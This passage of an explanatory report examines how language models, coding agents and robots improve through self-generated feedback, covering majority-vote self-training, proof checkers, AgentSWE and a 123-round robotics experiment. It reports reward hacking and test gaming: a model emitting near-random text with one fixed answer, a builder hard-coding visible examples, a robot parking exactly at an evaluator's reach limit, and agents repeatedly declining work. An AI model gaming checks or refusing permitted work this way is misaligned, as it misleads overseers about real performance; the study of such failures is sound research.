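The gains were also smaller outside logic puzzles. When the 4B model trained on 20,000 mathematics and science questions using its own verdicts, its scores on four mathematics benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and 2.9 points. Many of those questions had no answer that a program could check, so Qi and colleagues couldn't tell whether bad verdicts or the change of subject caused the smaller gains. Self-training also hardly changed the share of problems the model could solve within 32 tries. The model apparently learned to give its best existing answers more often, rather than to solve new kinds of problem.

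### Learning from the majority answer

A model can also judge its answers by how often it repeats them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. This works if the wrong answers differ from one another. For example, if 8 of the 32 answers are right and no wrong answer appears more than 5 times, training rewards the right answer. But if 12 answers share the same mistake, training rewards that wrong answer instead.

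The method at first improved accuracy on unseen competition problems, which roughly doubled at its peak with each of three training sets. With two of the sets, the peak was about as high as with true answers. With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving the model.

During the collapse, the model's reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question, which earned the maximum reward because all 32 answers agreed. The typhoid physician's learning environment was wicked in the same way, since his own actions produced the evidence that he was right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also reports that majority-vote rewards spiked during long training and that performance then dropped.

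Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. True labels for 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop training. Training also stayed stable when they took the majority answers from the original model and didn't update them. Training on only the easiest third of the problems worked too, and the researchers could identify those problems without labels by how often the model's answers agreed. The model then did about as well as when it trained on the full set with true answers. Self-training can therefore strengthen what a model already does fairly reliably, but the label-free methods worked by keeping to easier problems or to the original model's judgement.

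### Proofs and programs

A proof checker nearly eliminates the verifier's errors. For example, Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 10,000. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, fewer than one in 1,000 accepted proofs will be correct. If it instead accepts only one in a million wrong proofs, about 99% will be correct. An exact checker thus makes very rare successes usable for training, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about.

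The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that language models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago and have solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics this year. He considers automatic checking with Lean a key reason for this progress.

Software tests are also quick and easy to run, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limitation matters when coding agents build other AI agents from written requirements, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agents also received two example cases, and could submit versions of their work and see the scores on those examples. Six hidden cases then tested more of the requirement.

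In 11 of the 50 runs in which builders made an agent from scratch, the last score on the visible examples was at least 90 out of 100, but these agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One builder had written the two examples into the program.

Overfitting to the examples doesn't explain the whole drop. The hidden cases covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. Across the 50 runs, 58% of the traced hidden tests failed basic checks, mostly because the new agent crashed or ran out of time. An AI judge graded the rest against a list of criteria, so some of those grades may be wrong.

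The comparison is cleaner for tasks in which builders improved an existing agent, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. On a benchmark called PinchBench, one builder gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones. It had written instructions for the task categories it could see and used keywords to choose between them.

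Some feedback helped much more than none on two tasks, where going from no examples to two raised the average hidden score by about 30 points. Four examples brought no further gain, but the averages are rough because each condition had only three runs. The builders included GPT-5.6 Sol but none of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so newer agents may do better.

Even carefully chosen software tests can contain many errors. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported that a widely used programming benchmark had flawed tests and that material from it had leaked into models' training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken. Tests that developers generate in bulk for training are unlikely to have far fewer errors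 than these benchmarks, which experts chose and reviewed.

### Work that is hard to simulate

Lee argues that progress in most other professions will be slower because developers can't build realistic training environments for them. He takes the idea from robotics, where the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and collected what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours. The skill transferred to a real robot without changes. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way, because a small error in the simulated friction between hand and hammer can teach a technique that fails in reality.

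Lee compares programming and mathematics to walking, because precise rules determine what a program does or whether a proof is valid. He compares law, architecture, sales and teaching to hammering, because they depend on other people and the wider world. He therefore doubts the widespread expectation that AI will massively disrupt these latter professions in 2027 or 2028.

The argument combines two problems that need different solutions. A developer may be unable to simulate how a client will react to a proposal, or may have the client's reaction but not know whether the advice was good. *AgentSWE* shows that the second problem also exists in programming. Its builders could run their programs as often as the budget allowed, but the visible scores didn't measure everything the customer had asked for. Precise rules for running a program are therefore not enough for reliable feedback when the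 requirement is hard to test.

Lee's comparison also can't show how much of the difference between professions comes from feedback. Mathematics and programming have other advantages, including huge amounts of written material and sustained attention from AI companies. His explanation of why these two fields advanced first is plausible, but his forecast holds only if developers don't find adequate substitutes for realistic environments and exact checkers.

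### Substitutes for an exact checker

Combining several weak verifiers is one possible substitute. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. If an answer must pass both, 81% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones get through. On problems that the model solves 2% of the time, about 16% of accepted answers are then correct, compared with 6% with one verifier. The gain is smaller if the verifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

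Song and colleagues combined verdicts that the same model gave when asked in different ways. For Qwen2 72B, the best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points, and requiring all three methods to accept an answer raised it to 3.7. For the 1.5B model, the best pair gave 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 for the better of the two alone. Combining the verdicts helped because they agreed less than one might expect from a single model, but a convincing mistake can still pass every check.

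Developers can also train a model to judge solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. Learning to solve problems did not reliably improve judgement. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to solve problems raised the 1.5B model's accuracy only from 45.6% to 46.0% and lowered the 3B model's from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training to judge raised their accuracy to 62.3% and 65.7%, respectively.

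Surprisingly, learning to judge also made the models better at solving problems. Across six benchmarks, the 7B model's average accuracy was 38.4% after training as a judge and 38.9% after training as a solver. The judge-trained model used about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. But training as a judge relied on reference answers to determine which solutions were right, so the method gets more out of answers that already exist. The results don't yet show that a model can learn to judge legal advice by practising on mathematics.

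Training on work that developers can check improves work they can't check only if the gains transfer. There is good evidence for transfer between similar tasks. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training with true labels on logic puzzles about two or three people raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on puzzles about six to eight people from 10.3% to 21.4%. Transfer between different kinds of task was weaker. After self-training on mathematics and science questions, Gemma's accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from 31.0% to 33.2%, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 18.1% to 17.6%. That self-training relied on the models' own verdicts, so exact feedback might transfer better.

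Chen and colleagues note that recent models have improved at writing and conversation as well as at checkable tasks. This is consistent with transfer from checkable tasks, but developers also train models directly on writing and conversation. A stronger test would be to train a model further on checkable tasks alone, then have experienced lawyers or architects grade its work from before and after without knowing which was which.

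## What stops robots from improving through their own experience?

Robots can in principle use the same self-improvement loop as language models, but the verifier has to judge a physical scene, and someone or something has to prepare the scene for each new attempt. Several research teams made this work in 2025 and 2026, but a much longer experiment failed, and its detailed record helps explain why.

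### An experiment of 123 rounds

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents write all of a robot's software. The robot was an arm on a mobile base in a simulated kitchen. Its main task was to clear the top shelf of the fridge, then put the mustard and mayonnaise from the counter there. This took about 15 steps, and the condiments were out of view at the start.

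The robot ran a task program that called skills, such as finding or grasping an object. The skills could call external models, such as one that outlines objects in an image. One agent wrote the task programs, another rewrote skills after seeing records and pictures of their failures, and a third found and installed external models. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the first 75 rounds and GPT-6 Astra after that. People could repair only the harness, which consisted of the evaluators, the acceptance tests, the memory of earlier attempts and the description of the robot's motors.

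Each round had five steps:

1. The robot attempted its tasks, and an evaluator that could read the simulator's exact state judged each step.
2. An agent received a group of similar failures and proposed a change.
3. The first acceptance test replayed the recorded failure with the new code.
4. The next test compared the old and new code on fresh scenes and on a task that the agent never saw.
5. Changes that passed went into use in the next round.

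The agents made 847 proposals, and 57 changes to the skills passed the tests. Yet the robot failed all 486 of its attempts at the fridge task. It also failed all 256 attempts at a simpler task that Wang added later, moving an item from the counter to a cabinet. It succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts to put an item in the sink, but in nine of those successes an intermediate step had failed. In some, the gripper opened in the wrong place and the item happened to fall into the sink.

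### Three conditions for a useful change

Wang argues that an accepted change makes the robot better only if three conditions hold:

- The agent receives a description of the failure that gives its true cause.
- A fix exists within what the agent may change.
- The test can tell a better version from a worse one.

Ordinary programming often meets all three, because a failing test usually points to the fault, the fix is in the code, and the same test can confirm that the fix works.

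The robot met all three conditions when it learned to look for objects it couldn't see. At first, it picked out visible objects that resembled the condiments, and the agent tried to improve how it ranked them. People then corrected the evaluator to report that no camera could see the target. The agent then requested a model for choosing new viewpoints, found a bug in the one it received, and wrote a skill for looking around. Wang says that by round 16 the robot searched for hidden objects and these failures had disappeared, but the experiment's round-by-round record lists the same diagnosis in many later rounds, including the last.

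For much of the experiment, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The agent wrote a skill that parked the robot almost exactly at this limit. In 276 recorded successes, the distance was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. The arm then couldn't reach the object, so the record showed a success for the parking and a failure for the grasp. An agent that tried to fix the grasp was working on the wrong step, because the cause was the parking position. The description of the motors also left out the lift that raises the robot's torso, which the robot needed to reach the top shelf.

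The robot also had trouble identifying the top shelf. One of its vision models could find shelves but couldn't identify which was on top, and another marked areas that covered several shelves. The agent kept adding geometric rules to solve this, until the skill had 3,056 lines of code and 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts to fix two recorded failures, the rules always fixed one and never the other. Wang then used a small vision-language model to identify the top shelf directly, and it was correct in all four pictures he tried.

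The agent was allowed to request external models, although Wang concludes that it couldn't switch to a different kind of model. It kept asking for improvements to the one it had. After a person suggested vision-language models, the agents installed some, but no skill called them. The robot never used any of the 12 models that the agents first installed in round 107 or later. The agents could therefore have fixed part of the problem, but they didn't ask for a different kind of model early enough, and the system had no step for connecting a new model to the robot's skills.

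To improve through its own experience, a robot needs a test that reliably separates changes that help from those that don't. The replay test required a change to fix at least 60% of the recorded cases, but most problems had only one or two cases, so a change that fixed one of two failed. At other times the tests were too easy. In rounds 40 to 65, 22 changes passed even though they had performed the same as the old code on fresh scenes. The results also varied by chance. When the system re-ran 36 comparisons in which the old and new code had performed differently, the difference did not recur in 16.

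The system recorded some ideas as failures without testing them. The agent could request a new model by writing a file in either of two places. For much of the experiment, the system treated files in one of those places as robot code and recorded them as failed attempts when they didn't move the robot. This happened to 88 proposals, 46 of which were about finding the right part of the fridge. The agent later declined to work on the problem 15 times because its history included a request that nobody had acted on. People fixed this by labelling each idea as tested or untested.

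### How much does one better step add?

Even a real improvement to one step may hardly affect the whole task. Let pⱼ be the chance that step j succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded. For a task with m steps, the chance of success is

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

The steps needn't be independent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Now suppose that a change raises pⱼ by Δpⱼ and leaves the other probabilities the same. Subtracting the old product from the new one gives

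gain in S = (p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁) × Δpⱼ × (pⱼ₊₁ × … × pₘ)

The first bracket is the chance of reaching step j, and the last is the chance of finishing the task afterwards.

Take a task with 15 steps. Steps 1 to 4 and step 10 each succeed half the time, and the other ten steps succeed 90% of the time. The chance of reaching step 10 is 0.5⁴ × 0.9⁵, or 3.7%. If engineers raise its success rate from 50% to 90%, the gain is

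0.037 × 0.4 × 0.9⁵ = 0.009

The robot's overall success rate rises by only about 0.9 percentage points, from 1.1% to 2.0%.

Wang points out that unreliable early steps make a later improvement both less valuable and harder to measure. But improving step 1 from 50% to 90% would also add only 0.9 points, because the robot would still fail at the later steps. An improvement to step 10 is harder to measure because fewer than 4 in 100 attempts reach that step, while every attempt tests step 1. Engineers need about 20 tries at step 10 with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That takes about 540 full attempts with each version, or 20 if they can start the simulator at step 10.

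The fridge task had the same problem. In rounds 66 to 123, the robot failed the first step in 57% of its 224 attempts at the task, and only two attempts got past the fifth. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 concerned perception, which came first in every task. In round 118, the agent improved the grasping skill, and the improvement held up when the system repeated the comparisons, including one on the task it had kept hidden. The robot still failed all 60 of its remaining attempts at the three main tasks.

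More rounds didn't necessarily bring more information either. The simulator reused the same four starting scenes for each task, and the fridge and cabinet results were identical from round 90 to round 102.

This was a single experiment with one main task, one kitchen layout and no controlled comparison. People repaired the harness 113 times, about twice for every accepted change, and both the agents' models and the robot's vision models changed during the experiment. The record is good evidence of how particular failures arose, such as the parking at 0.85 metres, but it can't show how much each cause contributed or whether a different agent would have succeeded.

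### Learning from estimates of progress

The projects that succeeded mostly began with a policy that could already do the task some of the time. Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a model on human demonstrations to choose actions and to predict how many steps remained before the goal. They then used the predictions as a reward:

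reward = predicted steps left before an action − predicted steps left after it

A frozen copy of the model predicted how many steps remained in the task, and the reward was the decrease in that number. If the prediction fell from 40 steps to 37, the reward was 3. If the robot dropped the object and the prediction rose from 40 to 80, the reward was −40. An attempt counted as a success when the prediction was close to zero. Because the copy was frozen, the method for scoring attempts stayed the same while the policy changed.

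Real robots that pushed blocks around a table improved from about 63% success to 87–88% in about 20 hours. One person supervised three or four robots, returned fallen blocks and occasionally rearranged the others. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which tends to spin when pushed. The robots' training data contained no bananas, but success rose from 63% to 85% after about eight hours of practice. The robots learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. The result is good evidence that practice can teach a robot to handle a new object, although the table and the robot arm were familiar.

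The researchers tested the reward mainly by its effect on learning. In simulation, policies improved less when the reward model had not learned from images and text together. In a simulated task where the robot had to insert a peg in a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was all the way in, so the researchers added a reward based on the simulator's exact state. Training for too long lowered the success rate, possibly because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the reward.

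Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, used a separate judge called VLAC, which compares two images and estimates how much closer the second is to the goal. They trained VLAC on more than 4,000 hours of videos of people and robots, assuming that later images normally show more progress. With its feedback, a robot improved from about 30% success to about 90% within 200 attempts on four real tasks, including unfolding a mat and scooping rice. Each measurement used only ten trials, so a score of eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

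The researchers tested VLAC by measuring how closely its progress scores followed the order of images in unfamiliar videos. A model could pass this test just by raising its scores as a video goes on, so comparing successful and failed attempts is more useful. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for successful videos and 0.44 for failed ones. The two groups therefore differ on average, but these figures don't measure how often VLAC misjudges a single attempt. The robot's final tests used the same four tasks it had practised.

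### Practising without resetting the scene

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, avoided most of the work of resetting scenes by choosing eight tasks in four reversible pairs. After opening a drawer, for example, the robot can practise closing it. Their system, FIND, uses a vision-language model to work out which tasks are possible in the current scene, and gives more practice to the tasks the robot does badly. If the robot stacks cubes successfully 40% of the time and opens the drawer 90% of the time, FIND gives these tasks weights of 0.6 and 0.1. When both are possible, the robot is six times as likely to practise stacking as opening the drawer.

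The vision-language model also judged each attempt from pictures taken before and after it. In a separate test, its verdicts matched the human labels on all 100 pairs, so its true error rate on similar pictures was probably below 3%. By human assessment, the robot's average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9% over five training runs. The model's final estimate was 70.4%, so there is little sign that the robot had learned to fool it.

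In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to restore the scene 30 times, usually because an object had fallen into an awkward position. The final tests used the same eight tasks and workspace as the practice, so they show that the robot became more reliable at familiar tasks, but not that it could handle new ones.

### Rebuilding failures in simulation

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used real failures to decide what a robot should practise in simulation. A vision-language model watched videos of failed attempts and identified the step that went wrong and the likely cause. Software then rebuilt the scene in a simulator and varied the conditions that seemed to matter, such as the position of a drawer. The robot's policy learned from successful demonstrations in the simulator, then practised there with a reward for completing the task.

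The model's diagnosis matched human labels for both the step and the cause in 69 of 80 attempts. The researchers also compared simulated and real success rates for 24 versions of the policy and found a correlation of 0.76, so the simulator was a useful but imperfect guide to real performance.

On a real robot, success under the conditions that had caused failures rose from 26% to 90% across four tasks. When the researchers varied the simulated conditions broadly instead of using the diagnoses, success reached only 77.5%. This comparison is a controlled test of Wang's first condition, and it suggests that knowing the cause of a failure helps.

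Yu and colleagues describe the test conditions as out-of-distribution because the original demonstrations didn't include them. But the improved policy had trained on simulated versions of those conditions, so the 90% doesn't show how it would do under conditions that nobody had diagnosed. The researchers also repeated the process three times on a bowl-stacking task, and success rose from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. Each measurement used 20 trials, so the last two gains were two additional successes and then one, which could be due to chance.

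### Learning from a coach

In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied multi-step tasks in simulated kitchens. Their policies could often do each step separately but stopped making progress partway through the full task. A vision-language model acted as a coach, choosing the next step from a prepared list. The researchers kept only the successful attempts, replaced the coach's instructions with the original instruction, and trained the policy on these attempts. After that, the policy worked without the coach.

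On 18 tasks it had already trained on, the policy's success rate in new kitchens rose from 47.4% to 56.8%. It reached 59.3% when the coach received a description of the simulator's exact state, which a real robot wouldn't have, instead of pictures. The same amount of extra data raised success only to 49.4% when it came from human demonstrations and to 51.9% when it came from the policy's own unaided successes.

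The researchers compared the coach with a rule that read the simulator's state and always named the right step. The coach, which worked from pictures, achieved 91% of the rule's improvement. Even with the right instruction, only about 13% of stalled attempts completed the next part of the task within the time limit, up from about 3%. Not knowing the next step therefore explains only some of the stalls.

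The coach also made mistakes. Letting it intervene during the final test lowered success from 47.4% to 41.9%, because it interrupted some attempts that would have succeeded. These mistakes did less harm during training, because the simulator identified failed attempts, which the researchers discarded. An unreliable coach can still produce good training data if a reliable verifier checks the results.

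### What do the successes have in common?

The successful projects all had a workable way to judge attempts and start new ones. But Wang's experiment did too, since the simulator could reset the scene and determine exactly whether the robot had completed the task.

| Project | What judged attempts | How new attempts began | Success before practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues | Predicted steps to the goal | A person helped to rearrange the objects | About 63% on real robots |
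| Zhai and colleagues | Comparison of images | In some versions, a person set up difficult starting positions | About 30% |
| Fang and colleagues | Comparison of images | The robot switched to another possible task | 55% |
| Yu and colleagues | The simulator | The simulator reset the scene | 26% under the failure conditions |
| Tao and colleagues | The simulator | The simulator reset the scene | 47% |
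| Wang, fridge task | The simulator | The simulator reset the scene | 0% |

An important difference is that the other robots already succeeded fairly often. Every complete attempt at the fridge task was judged a failure, so those verdicts couldn't show which changes were helping. The agents had to rely on verdicts about individual steps, some of which were wrong. The fridge task was also longer than most of the others.

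Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that a policy's initial ability affects how much it improves. When they skipped the simulated demonstrations and started with reinforcement learning, success under the failure conditions rose only from 26% to 32.5%, because the policy succeeded too rarely to learn much from its rewards. But a robot doesn't always need early successes. Schroeder and colleagues trained simulated robots with progress scores, and the robots learned some tasks after starting with random movements.

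Two other systems, ENPIRE and ASPIRE (2026), are more like Wang's because they use coding agents. According to Wang, ENPIRE's agents revise the training code for real robots, while a separate part of the system automatically resets the scene and verifies the results. Its robots reached near-perfect success on dexterous tasks. ASPIRE's agents write and repair control programs using detailed records of each attempt, and the system achieved large gains on several benchmarks. Both fit Wang's view that good feedback matters, but Wang's summary omits their verifiers' error rates and how far the test situations differed from practice.

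### Would stronger agents be enough?

Wang argues that the agents were rarely the main obstacle. On the fridge task, neither replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra nor giving Astra more time to reason led to success. Changing the instructions had a clearer effect. After a warning that the tests would reject narrow repairs, the agent declined almost every problem for two rounds. After people explained that rejected attempts could help later ones, 11 of its next 12 attempts were real changes. But these comparisons are weak evidence about stronger agents because other parts of the system were also changing.

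A stronger agent might have asked for a vision-language model much earlier, and might have fixed more of the harness if people had allowed it to. When the agents declined to make a change, they often cited real faults in the harness that only people could repair. But an agent that can rewrite its own tests can also make them easier to pass. Wang suggests replaying old decisions under each proposed change to the harness and checking which would come out differently. The system would also need some test cases that the agents never use to choose their changes.

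Making the agent more capable wouldn't by itself fix a false description or supply missing evidence. A stronger agent could have learned to park at 0.85 metres even sooner. If the robot almost never reaches step 10, the agent has little evidence about that step unless it can start the simulator there.

Stronger models could also help as judges. The five models that Fang and colleagues tested correctly judged 95% to 100% of the before-and-after pictures. But those pictures showed whether a task was complete, which is easier to see than why an arm failed to reach an object. Wang suggests that the evaluator look for the cause by trying the movement itself from the same position. If the evaluator can't reach the object either, the robot probably parked in the wrong place.
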